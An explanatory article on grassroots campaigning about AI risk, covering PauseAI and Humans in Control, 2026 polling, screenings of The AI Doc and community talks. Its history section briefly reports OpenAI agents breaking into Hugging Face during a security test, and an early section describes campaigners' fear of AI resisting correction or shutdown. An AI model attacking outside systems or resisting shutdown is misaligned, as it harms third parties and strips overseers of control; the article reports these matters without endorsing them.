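# Grassroots Mobilisation on AI Risk Through Film Screenings, Discussion Events and Community Groups

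## What grassroots mobilisation on AI risk is

In grassroots mobilisation on AI risk, campaigners who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe try to build public pressure for limits on it. They show films, give talks, run discussion evenings and set up local groups, often in libraries, churches, workplaces and civic clubs. Volunteers do most of the work. The field is young and still small. PauseAI, one of its older groups, dates from 2023, and the march that PauseAI UK describes as the largest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI drew about 300 people.

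### What campaigners fear, and why they went to the public

Campaigners' central fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Companies train today's AI systems on very large amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a trained system and confidently predict what it will do in a new situation. Campaigners argue that a system that had different aims from its makers and could out-plan them might resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. At worst, they say, people would permanently lose control and humanity would die out. Many do not claim to know that this will happen, but think the chance is too large for a few companies to take on everyone's behalf. Many also campaign on present-day harms such as job losses, scams and surveillance, but by "AI risk" they mainly mean the catastrophe.

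People with these worries long took them to researchers, who might make the systems safer, and to officials, who might regulate the companies. Some now think they also need to build public support, because a legislator who finds the argument convincing may still do nothing if acting means fighting a rich industry and hardly any voters have asked for it. Humans in Control, an American group, calls political will "the current main gap" and does not expect the companies' voluntary safeguards to be enough. PauseAI UK holds that only deep public support can overcome industry lobbying. Neither group thinks that public pressure replaces expertise. Humans in Control says an international agreement would also need policy drafting, diplomacy and technical work on verification.

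The diagnosis is plausible, but it is the campaigners' own, and both groups set it out in posts that also ask readers for money.

### Awareness-raising, mobilising and organising

Awareness-raising gets people to know or worry about an issue, whether or not they act. Mobilising gets people who already care to act, for example by signing, writing or marching. Organising trains people to lead others, so that a group lasts and grows without its founders.

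The distinction between mobilising and organising comes from Hahrie Han, an American political scientist, who compared more and less active local chapters of national associations in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). Mobilisers, in her account, try to involve as many people as possible by making action quick and easy, and don't try to develop people's skills or motives. Organisers work with fewer people. They hand over real responsibility, coach those who take it, and build ties among members, expecting some to go on to recruit and lead. Han found that the most active chapters combined the two approaches.

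One evening shows the difference. Suppose that a library screens a documentary about AI to forty people.

- The film ends, a speaker takes questions, and everyone goes home better informed and perhaps more worried. This is awareness-raising, and its result is whatever the forty still know or believe a month later.
- The host gives out paper and the names of local legislators, and twenty-five people write a letter before they leave. This is mobilising, and its result is twenty-five letters.
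- The host asks who would like to run next month's screening, and spends the following weeks teaching two volunteers how to book a room, lead a discussion and find hosts of their own. This is organising. Its result is a second screening that the first host did not have to run.

The distinction holds, but real evenings blur it. Strictly, mobilising assumes an audience that already cares, and people who came to see a film may not. An evening that ends with letter-writing therefore has to persuade people and mobilise them within about two hours. Writing to a legislator for the first time also trains people a little. The cases differ in what remains when the host stops working, whether that is opinions, a stack of letters, or people able to carry on. All three evenings drew forty people, so attendance figures can't be used to distinguish them.

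The campaign groups take different approaches. Humans in Control uses what it calls a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. This is organising in Han's sense, though the group says it is too early to judge whether the teams will continue without close direction from staff. PauseAI UK concentrates on giving people who are already worried something to do. It does not regard convincing more of the public as its comparative advantage, and leaves that mostly to other organisations and to the progress of AI.

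### The main organisations

- **PauseAI** (also PauseAI Global) is an international federation of national chapters that wants a worldwide pause on advanced AI development under a treaty.
- **PauseAI UK** is the federation's British chapter; it runs protests, local groups and lobbying of MPs on about £100,000 a year.
- **PauseAI US** shares the name but operates independently, with only informal links to the other chapters.
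- **Humans in Control** is a cross-partisan American group that wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 presidential election.
- **Pull the Plug** is a newer group concerned with the existing harms of AI.
- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute** (MIRI) is an American non-profit that argues against building superintelligence and drafts treaty text that PauseAI UK relies on.
- **ControlAI** is an advocacy organisation that briefs legislators on catastrophic risk.

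### From 2023 to autumn 2026

PauseAI began in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and grew slowly. By spring 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and one organiser ran the chapter largely alone. That June it brought about 60 volunteers from several countries to London for training. In August it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 UK politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments.

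In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a general-audience book whose title states its thesis about superintelligence. The book gave local groups an occasion to meet, and PauseAI UK held a launch party. The feature documentary *The AI Doc* came out in 2026, and groups could invite people to see it.

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. In August Gates handed the leadership to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, explaining that the work had become a multi-year effort to build a grassroots organisation and that Warnow knew far more about doing this. In London, the February march of about 300 people passed the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies at King's Cross. PauseAI UK organised it jointly with Pull the Plug, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers. PauseAI UK counts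 that as a success in bringing together two camps with a history of opposing each other. About half the marchers therefore came with Pull the Plug, whose main concern is the harm AI does now.

From July, events in the industry overtook the campaigns. During a cyber-security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Executives called for slower development, and at the end of the month President Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord for the companies to police themselves, as the Los Angeles Times reported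 in *At the epicenter of AI*.

The same article describes two gatherings from that week in the San Francisco Bay Area. Outside OpenAI's developer conference, dozens of protesters demanded an end to AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and complained about rents. At a technology day for older people in Oakland, pensioners and students discussed what is safe to tell a chatbot. AI had become an ordinary subject for community events without an AI-risk campaign behind them, and extinction was far from the main topic.

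This makes it hard to credit the campaigns with the growth of public interest in 2026. PauseAI UK itself expects to grow mainly because of progress in AI. Humans in Control tried to use the increased interest by organising a day of action on 14 November, "AI Reality Check", for which it asked volunteers across the United States to give presentations.

### What the public thinks

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys of randomly chosen respondents from 2026, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. The table combines some of his figures with autumn polls on the pace and dangers of AI from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*; and The Pulse of NH, *Most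 Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a report on a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

| Poll | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between | Roser |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace | Labow |
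| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026, adults nationwide | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

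(The Pew, AP-NORC and Ipsos questions are in paraphrase; Quinnipiac's is verbatim.)

Quinnipiac's 73% and Ipsos's 33% measure much the same fear, and wording probably explains most of the forty-point gap. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can honestly say that they are "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen, but would not call the risk high. Roser reasonably takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. A campaigner who tells an audience that three in four Americans expect AI to threaten their survival greatly overstates the result.

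People also worry more about some other AI risks than about extinction. The Pulse of NH reports that in the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so.

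More people support restraint on AI than fear extinction from it. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. When offered four options on pace, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

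Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, by a margin that depends on the question. Roser gives 56% of Democrats against 49% of Republicans on Pew's measure of concern, while Labow gives 76% against 54% on whether AI is moving too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the widest gap, from a poll of 18–21 September for the Economist in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov polls a panel that people sign up to join, and Roser excludes samples of that kind.

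Public concern about AI has grown over the years. In Pew's surveys, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The one direct comparison from before and after the summer's incidents does not suggest that the public changed its mind. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 55% said more harm in March and 53% did in September. However, a question about daily life may not capture fear of rogue agents.

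Chapman University's annual survey of American fears shows a high level of fear about AI in 2026, but it cannot show a rise, because the survey had never before included questions specifically about worries over AI, according to the Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presented the results as AI's first appearance in the top ten, with AI "harming the political process" third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Gazzetta.gr reports that 51.9% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of the first and 49.7% of the second, based on 1,221 adults who answered online between 7 and 21 April 2026.

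PauseAI UK claims that the British public and political class are more aware of the risks of AI than their counterparts in comparable countries. It cites no survey, and the American figures are not a substitute for one.

### Worry and salience

Salience is how highly people rank an issue relative to other issues. Someone can tell a pollster they are very worried about AI but not think about it unless asked. Politicians have more reason to respond to salience than to concern alone, because salience affects how people vote.

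In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for everything else. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, put AI last on the list of what drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

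Other evidence seems to contradict this. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, a second-hand account, reports that a September Emerson poll ranked AI regulation just after immigration and petrol prices among important issues. Some of the conflict comes from how the questions were asked. Voters can call several issues a major factor but can name only one as decisive, so a single-choice question pushes nearly every issue's share towards zero. Even in an open-ended Pew survey that UA.News also cites, government ethics came second with just 9%.

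Opposition to data centres is also distinct from concern about AI catastrophe. Voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the issue seems to matter to them in practice. But *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, reports on a survey its writers ran in August, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and even that falls well short of a fear of losing control of AI.

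The campaigns say they fill the gap between how much people worry about AI and how little priority they give it. PauseAI UK speaks of turning "loose public concern into a focused political force". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, is the sort of person they have in mind. He worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A campaigner would say that he lacks a group to join and an action to take.

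A sceptic could argue that people tell pollsters they are worried because they were asked, and rank AI low because they care more about prices. Polls cannot settle which account is right, since both predict high worry and a low ranking. Evidence on whether worried people act when given the chance, and whether they keep at it, would help. Humans in Control also acknowledges that people may care about the harms AI does today without wanting to organise around loss of control, and it tries to address this by connecting the two in its presentations.

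## Film screenings

A film screening brings people who worry about AI into one room and, if the host plans for it, gives them something to do before they go home. Film-makers and their partners run impact campaigns around the bigger documentaries, using screenings, guides, partner groups and calls to action to try to change opinion or policy. The main such documentary on AI is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026.

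### From release to follow-up

A film usually turns into a campaign in these steps:

1. The distributor releases the film. A festival premiere brings reviews, a cinema run gives local groups a date to organise around, and home viewing follows.
2. Local hosts get permission to show it. A disc or a streaming subscription normally covers private viewing only, so a library or club needs a licence from whoever holds the public-performance rights, often for a fee.
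3. Someone pays for the seats. It may be the audience, a sponsor, or a distributor that gives previews away in the hope of word of mouth.
4. The campaign publishes a discussion guide, so that a host who knows little about the subject can still lead a conversation.
5. After the credits, a panel takes questions, or people talk in small groups at their tables.
6. The host makes the ask, which is the specific action that an event requests of those who attend.
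7. The host follows up with everyone who left a name, ideally with an invitation to something soon.

The film-makers and the distributor control the early part of this process. Local hosts choose the panel, what to ask of the audience and how to follow up, and their goals for the evening may be quite different from the film-makers'.

### Earlier films

Campaigners were making films about AI before local groups existed to show them. *Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short drama in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, made it to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva.

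*Do You Trust This Computer?* followed in 2018. Its director, Chris Paine, interviewed Elon Musk, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and well over a dozen other academics, authors and executives about AI, which, as VICE put it in a review, may one day be beyond human control. Musk paid for the public to stream the film free for a weekend. PauseAI did not yet exist, so worried viewers had no local PauseAI chapter to join.

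### What *The AI Doc* argues, and who made it

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell, a maker of short animated documentaries. The producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Ted Tremper, who comes from comedy and journalism. Roher is also the main character. He is about to become a father and asks experts whether this is a good time to have a child.

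Tremper describes the film's structure in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind “The AI Doc”*, a podcast episode from the week of release. Roher first learns how the technology works and how it might go wrong, up to human extinction. He tells his pregnant wife, who sends him to find some hope. He interviews enthusiasts but can't reconcile what they say with the warnings, so he interviews Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies are building the systems. According to Fortune (2026), some of the darkest moments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advises against having any more children, and the brightest from Peter Diamandis, who thinks AI will give people powers they can hardly imagine. The executives don't resolve the disagreement. When Roher asks Altman to reassure him that everything will be fine,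 Altman answers, "That is impossible," as TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports.

The film-makers broadly argue that AI's benefits, such as cures, cannot be separated from its dangers, such as weapons, because both come from the same technology. They say that competition leaves companies and countries little room for caution, but that people are making these choices and could choose differently. According to TechRepublic, Roher and Tyrell's remedies are stronger international coordination, more corporate transparency, legal accountability and regulation that adapts as the technology changes. They cite the effort to manage nuclear technology in the mid-twentieth century as a precedent.

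Tristan Harris, one of the interviewees, adds in the podcast that new cancer drugs would not stop anyone from making a bioweapon, but a bioweapon could stop the world from ever enjoying the drugs. That is a reason to deal with the dangers first. How strong a reason it is depends on how likely the disasters are, and the people in the film disagree about that.

Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit best known for criticising social media. Their involvement in the film went well beyond giving interviews. Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of their podcast before he met them. After ChatGPT came out, they contacted him and Kwan about what was coming, and Kwan recruited Tremper by sending him one of their talks. The Center now runs much of the campaign around *The AI Doc*, so its praise for the film comes from a partner.

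### A short cinema run

*The AI Doc* premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the audience half laughing and half gasping when Altman, asked about having a child, said he wasn't scared and was expecting one in March. Focus Features, part of Universal, released the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March.

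*The AI Doc* earned $646,020 in its opening weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks, according to box-office records on The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 admissions over the two weeks, and about 70 tickets per cinema, on average, over the three-day opening weekend.

Kwan had urged people to see the film in a cinema so they could feel others laughing, crying and gasping around them, which test audiences had told the producers they liked. At two dozen tickets a day, many people who took his advice must have sat among empty seats. Harris and Raskin had hoped for a far larger audience. For a couple of years they had been saying that AI needed its own *The Day After*, the 1983 television drama about nuclear war, which Harris said more than a hundred million people watched in one night. The cinema audience for *The AI Doc* was about a thousandth of that.

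Box-office receipts don't count free previews or home viewing. Universal released the film for home viewing on 14 April, 18 days after it opened, and it later streamed on Peacock. For local hosts, the months after the cinema run may matter more than the run itself, because a film about AI can become topical again. Democracy Now! broadcast *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview with Roher and Harris, on 8 October, more than six months after the film's release, and introduced it by citing the AI-driven hacks and other incidents that had happened since. Tremper says the team avoided breaking news and looked for material that would still be true in six years. They had little choice, because the film took two and a half years to make, although they had once hoped to finish it in nine months.

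### Who hosted it, and on what terms

Some hosts showed the film for free before it opened. The USC School of Cinematic Arts' *The AI Doc* (2026) was a preview in Los Angeles on 24 March, free to anyone who reserved a seat, and Focus Features supplied the film. Emerson College's *Invitation* was to a free screening for its own community on 16 March, with Wang taking questions. The Arizona Technology Council's *The AI Doc* screening, held the same day for the trade body's contacts, was also free. NYU Tisch's *Screening* was for students and staff, and the internet scholar Clay Shirky was one of two speakers who answered questions afterwards.

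Other hosts covered or avoided the cost of a screening. In Rhode Island, the film society newportFILM got a local estate agent to sponsor a free showing and suggested a $10 donation. In Toronto, the organisers of the AI Collective's meetup for *The AI Doc* told people to buy their own tickets to an ordinary showing and ran only the discussion. Members of another social group arranged to sit together at a matinee and discuss the film afterwards at a nearby restaurant. Meeting at an ordinary showing requires no licence, budget or room, and was probably the easiest format to copy while the film was still in cinemas.

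Advocacy groups also held screenings. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of The AI Doc*, held at a Washington cinema on the film's opening night, offered snacks and soda and featured three campaigners: the Alliance's policy director, Joe Allen of the group Humans First, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, who also appears in the film. LISA's *Screening ‘The AI Doc’*, at a London centre for AI safety researchers, described the film as "the documentary everyone in AI Safety has been talking about", and 25 people signed up.

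Some hosts had no obvious stake in AI risk. The Thames Region Ecological Association, an environmental group in London, Ontario, held a public screening in August 2026 to get people talking about AI in work and everyday life (*Screening of The AI Doc at Grosvenor Lodge*, 2026). At least one host used the film, which is about the dangers of AI, to promote the use of AI. *The AI Doc*, a listing for a showing at a private members' club in London, England, included a code for £50 off a course in building "AI team-mates".

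The range is impressive for a film with such modest takings, but it is weaker evidence that the campaign reached new people. Universities, film societies, technology councils and AI meetups mostly draw people who already follow the subject or who like documentaries, and the AI safety researchers at LISA already knew the subject well. The producers described an audience of parents and neighbours who would rather not think about AI, and an environmental group's members are closer to that audience.

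### The discussion guide and the ask

In *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, the Center for Humane Technology asked readers to take friends, family and co-workers to the film, use its discussion guide to talk about it, and join what the Center calls the Human Movement. Focus Features and the university hosts also sent people to a "get involved" site that sold tickets and offered resources and ways to join an "apocaloptimist community".

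The Center describes the guide as a set of questions to start a genuine dialogue. It wants people to discuss with friends and family how everyone can come together to meet the challenge of AI. This assumes the film has persuaded them that there is a challenge and that the answer is collective. A viewer who dismissed Yudkowsky's claims would first need to discuss whether the challenge exists.

*The Social Dilemma Discussion and Action Guide*, written for a 2020 documentary on social media in which Harris also appeared, advises hosts to connect the problems people describe to terms in the film and to what is happening locally, and to ask why the matter is important to their town or group. Hosts can focus on just one of the film's three main themes to suit the audience. They should welcome laughter and commiseration, and close on a hopeful note with feasible steps the community can take. Such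 a guide helps inexperienced hosts a great deal, but it is a campaign tool, and hosts who follow it will not be running a neutral debate.

The Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc* offers a policy report called the AI Roadmap and membership of the Human Movement to viewers who want to know what to do. Both are based on seven principles. Companies should test AI products before release and should owe the public the same duty of care as drug or car makers. They should not design AI to seem human, use it to make people's work worthless, or harvest people's data. Governments should agree on international limits, and no small group of companies or governments should hold all the power over AI.

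The call for international limits comes closest to PauseAI's proposed treaty, but the Center justifies it by the danger that people will use AI to surveil, manipulate and destabilise, and doesn't mention losing control of AI. A viewer whom Yudkowsky has frightened about extinction is therefore invited to join a broad campaign about product safety, work and privacy. This may help recruitment, since polls find far more people worried about hacking and jobs than about extinction, but it does little for a campaigner who wants to stop superintelligence.

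### PauseAI's instructions for a screening

PauseAI's guide to local organising describes a public screening as a teach-in with a documentary in place of the talk, and suggests serving popcorn and snacks. It advises organisers to ask the audience, as soon as the film ends, to write to or phone their member of Congress. PauseAI gives more detail on letter-writing for teach-ins with a speaker. The organiser explains why contacting Congress matters and how to write a good letter, people write their letters by hand, and the organiser provides envelopes and stamps. A host could easily do the same after a film.

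Much of the remaining advice is practical:

- Libraries, community centres, universities, cafés, town halls and churches often lend rooms free or cheaply, if the organiser books ahead.
- The organiser should announce the event well in advance and share it with other local groups.
- People need directions to the exact spot as well as a street address, because a surprising number of newcomers give up if they can't find it.
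- The programme should include unstructured time for people to meet one another.
- Every event should end with next steps for anyone who wants to stay involved.

PauseAI also tells organisers to set numerical goals, such as 50 letters to Congress or a team of ten volunteers. Hosts can then measure results other than attendance or the number of hands raised at the end. The guide lists film nights for existing volunteers separately, under social events, with no call to action.

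The makers of *The AI Doc* take a gentler approach. Wang credits Tremper with the idea that the film is like a first date, when the aim is to get a second and a third, not to propose marriage. By that reasoning, it is too soon to ask people who had given AI little thought before that evening to write to Congress straight after the film. PauseAI's advice makes more sense if motivation fades so fast that someone who doesn't act that night probably never will. Neither offers evidence, and the right approach may depend on the audience. A good compromise is to invite people to a specific meeting within the next few days. PauseAI recommends this kind of invitation for recruiting volunteers, and it would also provide the second contact that Tremper has in mind.

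Feature films leave little time for discussion or requests for action. The Thames Region Ecological Association advertised its screening of *The AI Doc* for seven to nine in the evening. The film runs for 104 minutes, which leaves 16 for seating people, holding the community discussion and making any requests. An organiser who wants attendees to write letters would do better with a short film or a three-hour booking.

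### The critics, and the film-makers' answers

Rotten Tomatoes counts 86% of 57 reviews of *The AI Doc* as positive. The negative reviews are useful to anyone planning a screening, because someone in the audience may well raise the same objections.

TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) complains that Roher and Tyrell are too kind to the chief executives, giving them as much credence as their critics and hardly addressing the fact that they stand to make a fortune if everyone adopts AI. The executives describe a future of plenty in which nobody has to work. Only later, and briefly, do the film-makers address the obvious problem that insurers, among others, will still expect payment from people who have lost their jobs to AI. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, finds "too much access and not enough thought".

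Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the film "sane-washes the loudest doomers" by leaving out their wilder opinions. It quotes newsletter writer David William Silva, who says these interviewees calmly and confidently predict extinction without evidence.

One critic thinks the film is soft on the industry, and the other thinks it is soft on the industry's gloomiest opponents. Both could be right. Each objects that Roher lets people make enormous claims and then moves on to the next interviewee.

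The producers worked this way on purpose. They interviewed more than 40 people on camera, and Wang says that Tremper asked them to convince him, so that the film could represent each view properly. Wang also feared that any camp that felt left out would try to discredit the film. Tremper observes that the executives have all said publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm, and that Roher got no comfort from them. The producers were explaining their aims just before the film opened, not answering particular reviews. Their explanation is a fair defence of interviewing everyone, but it doesn't show why Roher could not have pressed Altman harder about money, since a viewer can hear the strongest case for a view and still learn who profits from it.

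The film may also frighten people more than it helps them. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, which takes the warnings seriously, quotes Harris's remark that friends of his who work on AI risk think "their kids won't see high school", and apologises to readers for bringing this up in a film review. A journalist who watched the film alone before interviewing Kwan and Wang kept telling them, "It's over, man." Kwan told him to trust the process. Kwan thinks viewers need to grieve together for the future they had expected, and the journalist said he had wished for someone to talk to when the film ended. This is the best argument for holding a screening with a discussion instead of sending people a link.

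In October, more than eight months after the premiere, the director, Roher, told Democracy Now! "I'm really scared" and said he was struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned. If he has trouble reaching the optimism in his film's title, a host should not expect an audience to reach it during a short question-and-answer session.

TheWrap's reviewer calls the film's ending unproductive, comparing it to the moral of a *South Park* episode, that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best. Kwan replies in the podcast that the last act lists many ways of getting involved. He hopes viewers will leave certain only that the current path is not the one they want, and thinks people then have to address AI in their own line of work. He, Wang and Tremper did so by helping to start the Creators Coalition on AI, which brought the leaders of Hollywood's unions together to compare their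 concerns. This is a concrete answer for people in the film industry, but most viewers have no prominent colleague to set up a coalition for them, so in practice the local host has to tell them what to do next.

### How a panel can redirect a film

A host can also steer the audience towards views the film-makers did not intend. Dartmouth College showed *The AI Doc* to a well-filled hall on 28 May. Daniel Rockmore, the mathematician who organised the evening, asked the audience to watch critically, then discussed the film with four other professors. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* reports that the panel agreed the film had brought diverse voices together but had amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment, contracts and customers, when it should have dealt with the harms AI is doing now.

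Each speaker then moved the conversation further from superintelligence. Susan Brison, a philosopher, asked about the growing wealth inequality that the AI race makes worse. Thalia Wheatley, a neuroscientist who studies conversation, warned that chatbots push people into idiosyncrasy by affirming whatever they are told. When a student about to graduate asked what practical steps to take, Roopika Risam, who chairs film and media studies, urged students to build strong relationships with one another, because many jobs come through other people and AI lets students avoid dealing with people.

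Nobody at Dartmouth proposed a letter, a petition or a movement to join. The suggestion was, in effect, to talk to other people face to face. An AI-risk campaigner would call this a missed opportunity, but Rockmore had asked for critical thinking and got plenty of it. The panellists also disagreed with the film less than they suggested. David Kraemer, a cognitive scientist, objected to the feeling that AI has fallen out of the sky and that nobody can do anything about it, and he suggested regulation that everyone could support. Wang and Kwan say almost the same thing about their film.

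Campaign groups can avoid this by choosing the speakers, as the Alliance for Secure AI did in Washington, but that makes the event less independent, and sceptics may not come. According to newportFILM, the panel at its showing consisted of three professors and Briana Vecchione, a researcher at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. Such panels give a film credibility with an audience, but they also make it hard to predict what viewers will conclude.

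### A screening for legislators

In October 2025 PauseAI UK screened Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047 in the Houses of Parliament. SB 1047 was a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, the British government had delayed its own AI bill, perhaps until 2027 or later, and PauseAI wanted MPs to see what sort of lobbying to expect. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, spoke before the film about the lessons of the fight over SB 1047.

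PauseAI told supporters in its newsletter that volunteers and MPs had attended. When PauseAI UK later asked for donations, it listed the screening among its achievements and wrote that it had helped to inform MPs and peers. A reader publicly asked how many had come, saying that one or two would mean something different from dozens and that he remembered Miller telling him it was nearer one or two. The reader was very probably Trazzi, since he thanked Miller for hosting the film and Miller addressed him as Michael. Miller agreed that the event had been "quite small" and said he thought two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff had come.

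Miller didn't contest the point. The original wording wasn't false, but "MPs attended" could mean two or forty, and a donor would have wanted to know which. A small turnout matters less here than at a public screening, because one legislator who later proposes an amendment may be more valuable than a full cinema. No such result has been attributed to this screening, though. Miller credited PauseAI UK's most useful relationship with an MP to notes the group had written for speeches in a debate that December.

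### *Ghost in the Machine* and a rival account of the danger

Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* premiered at Sundance the day before *The AI Doc*. Veatch sees the danger in the people who hold power. She traces AI to the beliefs of those who built Silicon Valley, including their support for eugenics, and argues that AI would not function without exploited workers. According to Sundance's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, she came to make the film after an AI company invited her to try a tool that would supposedly democratise film-making. She found the system troubling, and when she asked the company about it, she was told not to ask such questions.

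The film treats artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in every area, as a sales pitch to investors. If that is right, campaigners who warn about superintelligence are helping the companies by advertising how powerful their products will become. The Dartmouth panel thought the same of *The AI Doc*. AI-risk campaigners can answer that a company may exaggerate a product and still build a dangerous one, and the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents makes it harder to dismiss all their fears as salesmanship. The break-in does not weaken Veatch's point about who gains and who loses from AI.

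Hosts of *Ghost in the Machine* screenings include The Citizens, a British campaign group. The events resemble those for *The AI Doc*. One host offered free entry, sponsored food and drink, and a discussion afterwards, and asked the audience to consider who is building AI and what people will become in a world dominated by technology. Viewers of Veatch's film would be more likely to leave wanting stronger rights for workers than an international pause.

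The makers of both films were also billed together on a panel called "Beyond the Hype". One question drafted for the panel was about money, since two men had made one film on a large budget and a woman had made the other on very little. Another began with the questioner admitting that they had come away from both films unsure what to do.

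## Public talks and discussion evenings

A talk or discussion evening costs less than a film screening because the host needs no licence and volunteers can repeat the event for as long as people keep coming. Organisers advertise these evenings in much the same way, as free events about AI that are open to everyone and require no expertise, but their purposes can be quite different.

In a persuasive talk, the speaker tries to convince the audience of a conclusion and usually ends by asking them to do something. In an open discussion, the organiser chooses a subject and perhaps some ground rules, but doesn't aim for a conclusion or ask people to do anything afterwards. In a deliberative event, the organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, give everyone a balanced briefing, and survey them before and after to see whether their opinions changed.

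These events differ in what would disappoint their organisers. A speaker who wants to persuade is disappointed when people go home unconvinced. The host of an open discussion doesn't mind that, but does mind if everyone agrees or one person talks all evening. Researchers who run a deliberative event should be content with any shift in opinion, or none, as long as the sample and the briefing were fair.

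### Talks that aim to persuade

Humans in Control asked its volunteers to give talks across the United States on Saturday 14 November 2026. Its public notice, *AI Reality Check*, advertised a brief, jargon-free talk that would explain the technology and its dangers and suggest "commonsense steps" for keeping people in charge of it, with audience participation and practical ways to take action. The notice presented the event as being about jobs, children and the future. It did not mention superintelligence or the international agreement that the group ultimately wants, though a volunteer may well have covered both on the day. It did make clear that this was a campaign event, since it called the group a movement for AI rules and the talk part of a nationwide campaign.

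Humans in Control scheduled one of the talks for eleven in the morning at the public library in Issaquah, a town near Seattle. Libraries suit this kind of event because people of every political persuasion already use them, and a stranger is more likely to walk into one than into a campaign office. The group advertised on the events calendars of public radio stations in Washington State and New Hampshire. It is trying to build its strength in states that vote early in presidential primaries, as New Hampshire does.

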